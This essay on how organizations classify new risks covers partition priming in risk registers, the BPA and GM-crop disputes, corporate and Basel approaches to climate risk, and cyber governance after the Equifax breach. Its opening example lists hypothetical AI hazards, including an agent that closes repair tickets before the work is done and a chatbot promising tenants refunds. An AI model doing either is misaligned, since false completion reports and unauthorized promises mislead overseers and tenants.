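Suppose the property company's risk committee estimates how likely each category in its register is to cause the year's worst loss. The register has five familiar categories and a sixth called "other". Three AI hazards fall under "other": an agent that closes repair tickets before the work is done, a chatbot that promises tenants refunds, and a fault in a model that many landlords use. Based on the evidence, each hazard has a 0.02 probability of causing the worst loss, for a total of 0.06. The committee's w is 0.3, slightly higher than the decision analysts'.

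With six lines, the three hazards together get:

0.3 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.050 + 0.042 = 0.092

If the company replaces "other" with a line for each hazard, the register has eight lines and each hazard gets:

0.3 × 1/8 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0375 + 0.014 = 0.0515

The three estimates now total about 0.155. The committee now thinks AI is two-thirds more likely to cause the worst loss, although it has learned nothing new. Listing the AI hazards on separate lines has drawn the committee's attention to them but also made its estimate less accurate, since the evidence supports only 0.06.

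Even with a single line, the committee overstated the risk, because equal shares raise small probabilities and lower large ones. If the evidence put the combined probability of the three hazards at 0.30, the committee would estimate 0.26 with one line and about 0.32 with three, so separate lines would be more accurate. In this example, three lines give the better estimate whenever the true probability is above about 27 percent, whatever the value of w.

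A committee facing a novel risk doesn't know the true figure, and its w may be close to 1, as it was for students judging the Jakarta index. It would then give the AI hazards about a sixth of the probability on the shorter register and three-eighths on the longer one. Both numbers would mostly reflect how many lines the register had, even though they would look like risk assessments.

In most risk registers, staff score each risk separately, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that the wording of a question can change how many equally likely possibilities people start from. Students gave a median answer of 30 percent when asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15 percent when asked how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would occur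 on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Asking whether an AI agent will cause a serious loss this year also suggests two possibilities, so it may push estimates of a rare event towards one half. The number of other lines in the register would then affect those estimates less.

Dividing a category can also affect how important people think it is. In a 1988 experiment by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, business students assigned weights to what mattered in a future job. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group, who saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", gave the two parts a total of 0.44. A company that scores AI products against a list of criteria could likewise raise the weight of safety by listing several kinds of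 safety, or lower it by listing several kinds of revenue.

### Replications and attempts to remove the bias

Some of the early experiments were small, and one of Fox and Rottenstreich's comparisons had 22 people in one group and 20 in the other. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans recruited online, after registering in advance how they would judge success. They called the replication mostly successful but found weaker effects. One result that replicated came from a study that gave people some evidence, an excerpt from a job candidate's recommendation letter. In the original study, the median estimate of the candidate's chances was 40 percent with one wording and 23 percent with the other.

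The evidence that categories change decisions is weaker than the evidence that they change judgements. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between two options with real rewards, and 23 percent took the riskier one when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11 percent when it suggested more. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this result. A company's choice of categories may therefore affect the scores in its risk register more reliably than it affects managers' decisions.

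Ding and Feldman cite a 2020 study by Feng and colleagues in which experimenters grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university. Participants, including experienced human resources staff, tended to choose applicants who varied more in whichever characteristic defined the groups.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people show the same bias when they give lower and upper probabilities, so a company would probably not avoid the problem by asking for a range instead of a single number. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that earlier numbers kept influencing people's estimates even in a carefully designed questionnaire, and suggested correcting the answers afterwards with a statistical model. Clemen and Ulu had preliminary evidence that a simple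 correction based on their own model reduces the bias. A risk office could more cheaply ask two groups to score the same hazards on differently divided lists. If the groups' scores differed widely, the board could conclude that they contained little knowledge of the risk.

### When managers choose the label

The researchers supplied the categories in all these experiments, but managers often have to decide for themselves what kind of issue they are facing, from a description that could support several answers. Jackson and Dutton studied this step in *Discerning threats and opportunities* and found that an issue's features influenced how it was labelled. In the fault tree experiments, people instead adjusted their estimates to fit the categories they were given.

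A product team could cause both effects in a single product review without hiding anything. If its proposal opens with the expected savings and the agent's permission settings, which suggest gain and control, reviewers are likely to see an opportunity. If the proposal then lists privacy, security and legal risks, they will tend to divide their concern among those three.

There is some evidence that such labels affect what organizations do. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001) tested whether threats and opportunities lead organizations to act differently. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. Companies therefore have a reason to care whether executives hear a new AI risk described as a threat. The study gives less support to the idea that calling an AI product an opportunity makes a company careless.

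### From estimates to budgets

An experiment by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, comes closer to company politics because it involved dividing money. Executive MBA students played the investment manager of an imaginary consumer products company. The company had three divisions containing six regional units in total, and US health care was the only unit in its division. Students who divided the money among the three divisions gave health care a median of 33 percent, while those who divided it among the six units gave it 20 percent. An AI safety team might likewise get more money as one of three departments than as one of six teams, even with the same staff and work.

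Real companies also seem to spread money too evenly across their divisions. Scharfstein (1999), cited by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, examined 165 conglomerates and found that they invested too little in their strong divisions and too much in their weak ones, compared with independent companies in the same industries. Some economists blame internal politics. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb suspect that a habit of equal division contributes, since students in their experiments showed it without any internal politics. But Scharfstein also found that the pattern was weaker where managers owned more of the company, which suggests that incentives matter, though people may also think harder when their own money is involved.

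The students could not bargain over the list, whereas in a company the security department can argue that AI hazards belong on its line and a product team can argue that they need no line. Departments also see the year's losses and can then revise their estimates, which most participants in these experiments could not do. If the property company gives AI hazards three lines and they cause no serious loss for two years, a finance director may ask why they take up so much of the register. The committee might then merge them back into "other", whether or not the hazards had become less likely.

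## Field studies of a chemical risk and of climate risk

People in the experiments judged a fixed list of possibilities, mostly on their own, whereas a company deals with a new risk over years, as regulators, customers and campaigners respond to what it does. Researchers have followed that process over twenty years for bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, and over ten years for climate change. Bank supervisors have argued openly that climate change does not need its own risk category.

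### A danger that standard tests might miss

Chemists first made BPA in 1891. It became an important ingredient of polycarbonate, a plastic used in baby and water bottles, and of the resin that lines food cans. In 1993 scientists classed it as a possible endocrine disruptor, meaning it might interfere with the hormones of people and animals.

Endocrine disruption was a new idea that conflicted with a basic principle of toxicology, that the dose makes the poison. Under that principle, more exposure always means more harm, so a chemical that is harmless at a high dose should also be harmless at a low one. But early studies by endocrinologists, who study hormones, suggested that BPA could pose a higher risk at lower doses. If those studies were right, a laboratory could run the standard tests correctly and still miss the danger. More tests of the same kind could not settle the dispute, because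 the two sides disagreed about whether those tests worked.

Hardy and Maguire studied how organizations in Canada and Australia dealt with BPA from 1993 to 2013. They chose two countries with similar, centralized systems for managing chemicals, which are easier to study in depth than those of the United States or the European Union. They searched the journal *Science* and a service that collects environmental health news, as well as the archives of a national broadcaster and a national newspaper in each country. They also gathered documents from the websites of regulators, manufacturers, retailers and campaign groups. In 2011 and 2012 they interviewed 58 people: 19 regulators, 14 scientists, 12 representatives of manufacturers, 10 of campaign groups and 3 of retailers.

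They analyzed this material in five steps:

1. They noted who each group described as threatened, and by what. The threat was often something other than BPA.
2. They named the kind of risk this amounted to, such as regulatory or reputational risk.
3. They listed what the group did to manage that risk.
4. They judged whether each action strengthened or weakened the view that BPA was dangerous.
5. They put the actions in order of date and looked for signs that one group's actions had made another group's risk worse.

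For example, manufacturers warned that a ban on polycarbonate baby bottles would disrupt trade. Hardy and Maguire classified this as regulatory risk because the manufacturers were describing government as a threat to their own business.

### Who turned the chemical into what

| Group | Risk it managed | What it saw as the threat | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | Professional | Endocrinologists using unproven methods | Ran standard tests and criticized studies that departed from them |
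| Endocrinologists | Professional | Toxicologists using outdated methods | Developed tests for low doses and publicized industry funding |
| Manufacturers | Regulatory | New government rules | Funded research, lobbied and kept making BPA |
| Retailers | Reputational | Products that worried customers | Withdrew the products and sold "BPA-free" ones |
| Campaign groups | Reputational | Products that worried their supporters | Tested bottles, held rallies and lobbied shops and politicians |
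| Canadian regulators | Operational | Their existing procedures | Changed the procedures |
| Australian regulators | Operational | Pressure to abandon their existing procedures | Kept the procedures |

Each group in the table was worried about a threat to itself. Even the campaigners, whose purpose was to protect the public, risked losing credibility and donations if they ignored a widely discussed chemical. This fits the prediction that organizations restate a new risk as harm to themselves. But the method made that result more likely, because Hardy and Maguire looked for how each group described itself as threatened. Campaigners can worry about both babies and donors, but the table records only one of these concerns.

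The two groups of scientists faced the same kind of risk and attacked each other over it. Toxicologists complained that endocrinologists couldn't replicate their own findings. In reply, endocrinologists pointed to who had paid for the research. Frederick vom Saal, an American biologist, kept a running count of low-dose studies. By 2006, more than 90 percent of the government-funded studies in his count had reported harmful effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies had. Each side believed it was defending science and took every new paper from the other side as proof that this was necessary.

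Manufacturers had begun preparing in the 1990s, when their international association set up a group with a research budget of $20 million. They argued that regulators should disregard studies that used untested methods, and they set up several websites citing government agencies' findings that BPA was safe. Retailers had sold BPA products for years without treating them as risky, but began to act in the mid-2000s because of bad publicity, particularly about baby bottles. When Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian outdoor retailer, stopped selling polycarbonate bottles in December 2007, it told customers that the bottles were not defective and that it was responding to their concern.

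### Two regulators and one category

Regulators in both countries thought BPA threatened their ability to manage chemicals well. Both therefore faced an operational risk, but they disagreed about its source.

Canadian officials doubted that their procedures could assess endocrine disruptors or work through the backlog of chemicals that had been on the market for decades. In 2006 they introduced a fast-track program for these older chemicals, and in 2007 they announced that it would include BPA. Under the old system, scientists finished assessing a chemical before other officials considered what to do about it, and it could take another year and a half for the public to learn what the government was thinking. Under the new one, the directors responsible for assessment and management in the health and environment departments made the important decisions together.

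Australian officials saw emotion and political pressure in the debate over BPA, and thought the danger was giving in to them. They kept risk assessment separate from risk management, even physically. One official described the approach as establishing the science, drawing a line, and only then deciding what to do. Two Australian agencies examined BPA with traditional methods. One reported no detectable risk to infants, and the other found no detectable BPA in formula prepared in several typical bottles.

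So two regulators with access to the same research put BPA in the same broad category and reached opposite conclusions. An outsider therefore learns very little when a company files a new risk under "operational". The staff may think that the company's procedures are failing, or that somebody wants them to abandon procedures that work.

Hardy and Maguire conclude that the regulators diverged because of the two versions of operational risk, not because of differences in lobbying or regulatory systems. That is hard to establish from two countries. Kiss (2015), in *Where Did All The Baby Bottles Go?*, notes that Canada's decision on BPA was part of a multi-year, $816 million initiative to assess thousands of common chemicals. That funding and a mandate to reassess old chemicals gave officials a reason to question existing procedures whether or not BPA worried them. Hardy and Maguire count the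 fast-track program as a response to the risk officials perceived, but it could also have helped cause that perception.

An earlier study, Maguire and Hardy's *Organizing Processes and the Construction of Risk* (2013), looked only at the Canadian officials and compared their work on BPA with their work on a chemical whose risk was more familiar. Maguire and Hardy identified two sets of practices, which they called normalizing and problematizing, and found that each used the past differently. The later study describes the same contrast more broadly. People can treat a chemical like any other and apply what they already know, or single it out and question whether that knowledge is enough.

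### How separate worries added up

In the later study, actions that treated BPA as an ordinary chemical weakened the view that it was dangerous. They included running standard tests, quoting established experts and citing other countries' decisions as precedents. Challenging the accepted methods or developing new ones strengthened that view, and so did treating BPA itself as a special case. For example, a shop could take products containing BPA off its shelves without having any opinion on the science.

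Until about 2005, the two sides kept each other in a stalemate. Each new study that found harm made regulation more likely, which gave manufacturers a reason to fund more standard research and argue harder for it. In response, the endocrinologists developed their own methods further. After more than ten years of work, the two sides were no closer to agreeing on an assessment of BPA.

The balance changed when other organizations became involved. Canadian campaigners published a report on BPA in 2005 and later found that three major brands of baby bottle released more of it when filled with water and heated. In April 2008, the Canadian government published a draft assessment that declared BPA toxic. News that the assessment was coming led major retailers to remove bottles from sale, and customers of one Canadian retailer returned about 18,000 products. A shop that kept selling the bottles would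 have been defending a product the government had called toxic.

The pressure then spread to Australia. Campaigners there said they succeeded largely because Canadian colleagues had come to help them. In 2010 several large Australian retailers voluntarily agreed to phase out baby bottles containing BPA. The Australian government coordinated the agreement, although two of its agencies had found no risk. By 2013 the European Union, the United States, Brazil, China, Malaysia and South Africa had banned such bottles. The scientific methods were also changing. In 2012 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published the first comprehensive international guide to identifying endocrine disruptors.

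Hardy and Maguire call this network of interacting risks an ecology. Nobody designed it, and the two researchers found no sign of an organized coalition among Canadian campaigners, retailers and regulators. Retailers probably regarded the campaigners as opponents at times. But each organization made inaction riskier for the next by protecting its own position.

This result suggests that translation does not always bury a risk. Every organization in the study was managing something other than the chemical's effect on hormones, and the bottles were still withdrawn. The groups differed in how they could eliminate their own risk. A retailer could end its bad publicity only by removing the product, so managing its reputation also reduced its customers' exposure. A manufacturer could manage regulatory risk by preventing regulation, which did nothing about exposure. Anyone predicting how a translation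 will affect a new risk should therefore ask what the easiest way to manage the familiar one would be.

Even the retailers left part of the risk unaddressed. They began with baby bottles, which had received the most publicity, although BPA also lined food cans. In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice reported worrying levels in canned baby food, but Campbell Soup did not say until 2012 that it had begun to remove BPA from its cans. A retailer worried about its reputation needed only a bottle without BPA and had no comparable reason to check whether the replacement material was safer.

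Shops were responding to customers, so the withdrawals do not prove that BPA was dangerous. More recent assessments have moved towards the endocrinologists' view. The European Food Safety Authority has recommended cutting the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000. If that is right, the translations eventually pushed in a sensible direction, but people were exposed for two decades while the organizations argued.

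### A case that went the other way

Genetically modified crops also raised questions that scientists could not settle, but organizations' responses made the crops seem less risky over time. Hardy and Maguire reconstruct the American case from other researchers' work. The Department of Agriculture found it hard to justify approving the seeds on scientific grounds, so it protected itself from criticism by relying on favorable assessments by the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA was under political pressure to let companies sell the crops and adopted a permissive policy. Seed companies managed their regulatory risk by lobbying and getting endorsements from farmers' associations. By 2006, nearly 70 percent of American supermarket products had some genetically modified content.

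Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay responded as the BPA retailers had, removing modified ingredients to protect their reputations. But this did not start a chain of withdrawals, perhaps because regulators had called the ingredients safe. Concern about reputation can therefore keep companies' attention on a danger when an official body has just called a product toxic, but may achieve much less when official bodies have called it safe. A company that classifies an AI risk as reputational also relies on outsiders to draw attention to it, and the property company's tenants may have no customer campaign or government report to help them.

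### Whether interests came first

In Hardy and Maguire's view, an organization works out what its interests are partly by translating a risk, so they question the idea that organizations translate risks to serve interests they already have. Manufacturers opposed regulation because they had come to see BPA as a regulatory risk. If they had seen it as a strategic risk, they might have developed alternatives and even argued that BPA was dangerous, to persuade customers to buy the new products.

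Racovita and Spök (2022) give interests a larger role in *Strategic science translation in emerging science*. They examined disputes over animal studies of BPA and of genetically modified crops, and argue that people often fail to recognize how science can be used in contests over interests and power. Uncertainty and complexity make this easier because each side can find something in the research to support its position.

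The evidence from manufacturers doesn't settle which of these views is right. Hardy and Maguire report that manufacturers' accounts of BPA were highly similar, so no company had seen a strategic risk and behaved differently. An economist would say they agreed because they all made money from the same chemical. The regulators are better evidence for Hardy and Maguire, since two bodies with similar jobs came to want opposite things. Internal documents from a manufacturer in the early 1990s would help more than either, if they showed executives seriously considering alternatives before deciding to fight.

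### How far one chemical can be trusted

Hardy and Maguire acknowledge several limits. They could not cover every country whose organizations influenced the outcome. They held their interviews near the end of the period, when people already knew the outcome, though they checked these accounts against documents from the time. They also chose a case they describe as "extreme", in which a suspected danger became an accepted one. Researchers often choose such cases because the process is easier to see, but studying only successful campaigns can't show how often campaigns fail.

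Hardy and Maguire's coding also required a good deal of judgment. They chose the categories, assigned statements to them and built the theory from the result, but an official's complaint about media pressure could be evidence of operational risk, reputational risk or just irritation. They inferred that one group had influenced another partly from the order of events and partly from what people said, so a common cause, such as a worldwide wave of news stories, could explain some of the links. The evidence about retailers is particularly thin because it includes only three interviews, so their reasons for withdrawing the bottles are less certain than the withdrawal itself, which is on the public record.

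### Five companies and the climate

Climate change is a harder test because no shop can end it by withdrawing a product. In *An Inconvenient Truth*, Wright and Nyberg (2017) studied how five large companies in Australia (in banking, insurance, manufacturing, media and energy) responded to climate change between 2005 and 2015. They found that the companies' responses went through three phases.

In the first, framing, senior executives presented climate change as a business issue. They associated it with innovation, leadership and gains for everyone, and avoided talk of sacrifice. In the second, localizing, managers turned these statements into projects and measures, such as savings on energy, sales of green products and the satisfaction of employees. In the third, normalizing, the companies wound the projects back or absorbed them into vaguer programs for sustainability, and profit became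 the priority again. (Maguire and Hardy's "normalizing" means treating a chemical like any other, which is a different process.)

The insurer had an unusually direct reason to care about climate change, because worse storms lead to larger claims. Its executives first presented climate change as a threat to the core business, and staff developed programs around it. When the company's financial results worsened, its leaders refocused on the basic business and cut the budget for climate work, although the likelihood of storms did not depend on those results. A senior manager described the climate work as something that had been nice to have in good times.

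Wright and Nyberg found that criticism drove the companies from one phase to the next. Critics doubted the executives' early promises, so managers produced figures to show that the work was worthwhile. Because the figures measured benefits to the company, other managers and shareholders could reasonably ask whether a different project would pay better. Localizing gave climate change a measure and some owners, two of the five marks of a separate category, but the measure did not track the original problem, since emissions could rise even while the company reported excellent savings on electricity.

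This is much closer to burying a risk than anything that happened to BPA. But the ten years included a global financial crisis, and Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Any company would have had less financial reason to cut emissions after the repeal. Companies that attract researchers because they are prominent on climate are also likely to look less prominent ten years later, because they were unusually prominent at the start. Five cases can show how a decline happened, but researchers would need to compare them with companies that began with modest programs to show whether the three phases are typical.

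Hardy and Maguire suggest that campaigners could use translation against this kind of decline by trying to change which risk a company sees. If retailers feared for their reputations and demanded lower emissions from suppliers, the suppliers might begin to see carbon as a threat to their sales and invest in cleaner technology. Their own suppliers would then face the same demand, and so on back to the energy producers. The proposal is based on the BPA study, and the cases of the five Australian companies suggest one difficulty with it, which is that customers can check whether a bottle is labeled BPA-free much more easily than they can check a supply chain.

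### The case for treating climate as an ordinary bank risk

Over several years, the companies came to treat climate change as ordinary business. Bank supervisors, by contrast, deliberately put it into ordinary risk categories and explained why. The main statement of their argument is *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021), by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

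The committee divides the causes of loss into physical risks, such as floods and rising seas, and transition risks, which come from the move to a low-carbon economy and include carbon taxes, new technology and changes in what people buy. It then traces how each could reach a bank through the risks that banks already manage:

- Credit risk rises if a flood destroys a borrower's house or a carbon tax reduces a company's profits, because the bank may not get its loan back.
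- Market risk rises if investors suddenly decide that shares or bonds exposed to climate change are worth less.
- Liquidity risk rises if customers withdraw deposits and draw on their credit lines when the bank is finding it harder to raise money.
- Operational risk rises if climate change disrupts the bank's own work or exposes it to legal and compliance problems.

There is evidence for some of these routes. After Hurricane Sandy, house prices in flooded parts of New York City fell by nearly 20 percent, and three years later they were still 10 percent below prices in areas that had not flooded. Sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points at American companies whose suppliers suffered a major natural disaster. Polluting companies began to pay more for credit after the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. After reviewing many examples like these, the Basel Committee found no evidence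 that banks needed an additional risk category. Banks and several national supervisors had reached similar views. The committee later built its principles for managing climate-related financial risks on its existing framework.

This approach has a large practical advantage because the staff who already decide whether to make a loan can ask about flooding before the bank lends the money. If a separate climate team wrote a report on flooding, loan officers might not read it, even if it were excellent.

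But the committee's review was unlikely to find a loss that didn't fit banks' categories, because these mostly describe how a bank can lose money, while climate change is a cause of losses. Any new cause, from a pandemic to a faulty AI model, will eventually appear as an unpaid loan, a fall in prices, a shortage of cash or a failure in the bank's own operations. The staff responsible for each of these may not understand the cause, or notice when it affects all of them at once.

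Suppose a bank's credit, market and liquidity teams each estimate a 1 percent chance of a severe loss next year. If the losses were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the same storm would cause all three, the chance is one in a hundred. A bank that assumed independence would then underestimate the combined risk by a factor of ten thousand, even if each team had estimated its own risk correctly. The committee recognizes part of this problem, warning that climate change could break the usual relationships between the prices of different assets.

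The familiar categories also lack suitable measures. Banks estimate credit risk largely from past defaults, but the committee says past experience is of very little use because the speed of climate change is unprecedented in human history. It also reports that existing research generally does not estimate how changes in the climate would affect banks' losses. Studies that do estimate economic effects can differ even on the direction of those effects. One projects lower yields of corn, soybeans and cotton by the end of the century, while another finds almost no threat to American corn and soybeans and projects a 4 percent rise in farm profits. The committee recommends using scenarios, which describe several plausible futures without saying how likely each is. Adding this new method to an old category counts against the prediction that a department will manage only what it can already measure.

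### Long horizons and other people's losses

Critics of this approach have two main objections, one about time and one about who suffers. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made the first in a 2015 speech, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*. He argued that the worst effects of climate change will come later than most decision-makers look. Central banks look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and even those responsible for financial stability rarely look further than about a decade.

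According to a forecast cited by the Basel Committee, about $0.5 trillion worth of American homes will flood frequently by 2050, and about $1.75 trillion worth by 2100. More than two-thirds of these homes by value will therefore reach that point after 2050, when borrowers will have repaid most of today's mortgages. A bank that makes five-year loans is even less exposed, because it can check the flood maps at each renewal and stop lending if they show too much risk. Each loan therefore carries little climate risk, even if the town is steadily becoming uninhabitable. *Climate Risks in Banking Risk Drivers*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, says the effects of climate risk are not yet material for most banks but may become so faster than expected.

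The other objection is that a bank's risk can be small when other people's losses are large. Suppose a family has a $350,000 loan secured by a $500,000 house, and a flood reduces the house's value to $400,000. The family has lost $100,000, but the bank could still sell the house and recover the whole loan, leaving aside the costs of the sale, so the expected loss it calculates barely changes. The bank may also reduce its credit risk by refusing to lend in the area, which makes the family's house harder to sell.

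Similarly, a bank may finance a coal mine with a five-year loan that the owner repays on time. The loan is then good in every one of the bank's familiar categories, whatever the coal does to the atmosphere. The committee's wording reflects this limit. *The Basel Framework and Climate-related Financial Risks*, from SEACEN, a research and training center for Asian central banks, explains that the committee always writes of "climate-related financial risks" because an event such as an isolated heatwave might have no effect on banks' finances. The paper adds that the committee's standards have not covered wider environmental risks.

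Supervisors have a reasonable answer to the second objection. Their job is to keep banks safe, and elected governments are better placed to decide how much coal a country should burn. Their answer to the first objection is weaker, because a supervisor who waits until losses are visible may find that every bank wants to sell the same assets.

### What companies must disclose

Disclosure standards deal with the same two objections in different ways. IFRS S2, the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023, requires a company to report the climate risks that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, its access to finance or its cost of capital. This test concerns harm to the company and is close to the investors' test of materiality. But the company must also report its greenhouse gas emissions, including those from its supply chain and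 from the use of its products, which gives investors a measure of its effect on the climate.

The European Union's reporting standards use double materiality. Companies covered by them have to consider both how environmental and social problems affect the business and how the business affects people and the environment. The coal mine's emissions can therefore matter under the second test even if they never cost the company any money. Neither set of standards requires a company to emit less, and a company can measure something for years and then lose interest in it, as Wright and Nyberg's insurer did.

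### What supervisors found in practice

The Basel Committee's approach depends on banks changing how they assess credit and other familiar risks. By 2025, supervisors had found that this was happening unevenly. In April 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, proposed new climate requirements and said that companies had made progress but had more to do. In November 2025 the European Central Bank imposed a penalty of less than €200,000 on ABANCA, a Spanish bank, for missing a deadline to assess whether climate and environmental risks were material to it. Until a bank makes this assessment, it can't know whether its familiar categories cover the risk.

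The PRA's requirements took full effect in June 2026. In the International Bar Association's *Finance*, Samantha Brady, a lawyer at Slaughter and May, says that companies must "truly embed climate-related risk into broader governance" and stop viewing it in isolation. Under this approach, the supervisor wants companies to fold climate risk into existing departments, provided that those departments change their work. An examiner could test this by sampling loans in flood-prone areas and checking whether the climate assessment had changed the price, length or size of any of them. If it had changed none, the bank would need a good explanation.

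Some proposals go further than better assessment. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) describes an updated guide with suggested tools for including climate and nature-related risks in bank supervision. A capital buffer is extra money from a bank's shareholders that can absorb losses. Supervisors could require one before anyone knows which borrowers will default, which partly avoids the problem of missing data. The buffer would make the bank more likely to survive a wave of floods, but the family with the $500,000 house would still bear its loss.

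## How cyber risk moved through the company

Bank supervisors kept climate change inside credit risk and banks' other existing categories. Cyber risk, the danger that someone will steal data or disrupt computer systems, also began inside an existing department, because companies expected the IT staff who ran the computers to protect them. But over about thirty years it gained its own executive, the chief information security officer (CISO), and a regular place on the board's agenda. That makes it the closest precedent for giving AI risk a separate category.

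### What forced each step

In 1994 a group led by Vladimir Levin, a Russian programmer, broke into Citicorp's payment system and moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. In 1995 it hired Steve Katz, whom most histories call the first chief information security officer (CISO). Other companies were slow to add the role, and usually did so under pressure.

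| Date | Source of pressure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Breach at Citicorp | The bank hired a CISO |
| 2003 | California law | Companies had to tell residents about thefts of their personal data |
| 2011 | SEC guidance | Companies had to consider cyber risk when describing their risks to investors |
| 2014 | Breach at Target | The retailer lost its chief executive and hired its first CISO |
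| 2017 | New York financial regulation | Banks and insurers licensed in the state had to have a CISO who reported to the board |
| 2018 | Breach at Equifax | The company's new CISO reported to the chief executive |
| 2020–21 | Insurers' losses from ransomware | Insurers raised prices and demanded specific safeguards |
| 2023 | SEC rules | Public companies had to describe how they manage cyber risk and report serious incidents |

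Before the California law, a company could keep a data theft quiet. Once it had to write to everyone affected, a breach also led to news stories and lawsuits. By 2018 every state had a similar law. These laws covered personal data, so a company usually didn't have to give notice of an attack that stopped a factory without exposing anyone's records. As a result, the public record of cyber risk consisted mostly of privacy losses for years.

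Investors became involved after thieves stole 40 million card numbers from Target in late 2013. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended voting against seven of the retailer's ten directors. Shareholders re-elected all ten, but directors at other companies had seen that a breach could threaten their seats. In 2017 Verizon cut the price it was paying for Yahoo's main business by $350 million after Yahoo disclosed two huge breaches, which gave finance directors a figure for what a breach could cost.

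A breach mainly changed the company that suffered it, while laws also affected companies that hadn't been breached. Insurers influenced particular safeguards, such as requiring staff to confirm a login on a second device, but had much less effect on who reported to whom.

### Equifax in 2017

Equifax keeps credit records on most American adults and sells reports on them to lenders. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of 148 million people from the company. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated for 14 months, read more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former Equifax IT employees. The committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable" and puts part of the blame on the company's management structure.

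Susan Mauldin, Equifax's chief security officer, reported to the head of the legal department. An earlier security chief had reported to the chief information officer, who ran IT, but the two disagreed and the company moved the security job to legal. It kept the job there after both men left. According to the full staff report, *The Equifax Data Breach*, security and IT staff then worked together mainly when they had to, and information did not flow reliably between them.

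In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people and told them to install it within 48 hours. Struts was running on an old website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. One developer knew this but was not on the mailing list, and his manager, who was, did not forward the message. Security staff scanned the network the following week and missed the flaw. Equifax had no complete list of its software to check the result against.

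Attackers entered through the website in May and stayed for about eleven weeks. Equifax had a device that inspected encrypted traffic and could have revealed them, but it needed a valid digital certificate, and its certificate had expired 19 months earlier. The House Oversight Committee found more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. When staff renewed the device's certificate in late July, they quickly noticed suspicious traffic.

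### What the reporting line explains

Security specialists often object to a CISO reporting to the head of IT, who has to deliver systems on time and within budget and may see security work as a delay. Equifax avoided that problem because its CISO was independent of IT. But her staff could order a fix and have no way to confirm that anyone had installed it. The committee described this as a gap between writing IT policy and carrying it out. An independent reporting line can make a company less safe if it also separates the people who understand the danger from those who run the systems.

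The legal department may also have affected how senior executives heard about security. Its head, unlike Mauldin, belonged to the senior leadership team, so information about security usually reached the team through a lawyer. That resembles risk translation, although the staff report has more evidence of poor coordination than of anyone redefining a security problem as a legal one.

Other causes could have produced the same breach under any reporting line. Equifax had grown quickly and ran a complicated mix of old, custom-built systems. The expired certificates point to poor maintenance, and it isn't obvious that Mauldin's staff would have renewed them sooner if she had reported to someone else. Investigators who start from a disaster can also find a broken line of authority in almost any large company, including many that were never breached.

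Equifax first responded by replacing people. Mauldin and the chief information officer retired within days of the public announcement in September 2017, and the chief executive left later that month. In October the company fired a senior IT executive for failing to forward the email about Struts, although he was one of more than 400 recipients. Firing him did not explain why a company holding 148 million people's data relied on one person to forward an email.

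In February 2018 Equifax hired Jamil Farshchi, who had helped Home Depot respond to its breach, as security chief. He reported directly to the chief executive and, according to CyberScoop, had a three-part plan to change the company's security culture. Equifax also made security a factor in employees' annual bonuses. These changes gave the security chief more influence over IT without putting the position back under IT's control.

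Few of the 148 million had chosen to do business with Equifax, whose main customers were lenders. The company was unprepared to help them, and its website and call centers were overwhelmed as soon as it announced the breach. This was a remainder in the sense used earlier, because Equifax had staff responsible for protecting its systems but had made little provision for the people in its records. In 2019, two years after the theft, it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities, which turned some of the harm to outsiders into a loss for the company.

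### The SEC's 2023 rules

Equifax had also waited about six weeks after discovering the attack before telling the public. The SEC had issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and 2018, but McGuireWoods' *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Risk Management Strategy Governance Incident Disclosure Rules* (2023) notes that companies' practices still varied. The agency proposed binding rules in March 2022 and adopted them in July 2023. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Disclosure Rules for Cybersecurity Incidents and Governance and Key Takeaways* (2023) reports that the vote was 3–2, with both Republican commissioners against.

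There are two main requirements:

- Item 106 of Regulation S-K covers the annual report. A company must describe its processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks, the board's oversight of them, and management's role.
- Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers incidents. A company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and update the filing if important information was missing.

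The four-day filing deadline runs from when the company decides an incident is material rather than from the attack, so a company that is still investigating may have much longer to file. According to NIRI's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management Strategy Governance and Incident*, incident filings began in December 2023 for most companies, and smaller ones had another 180 days.

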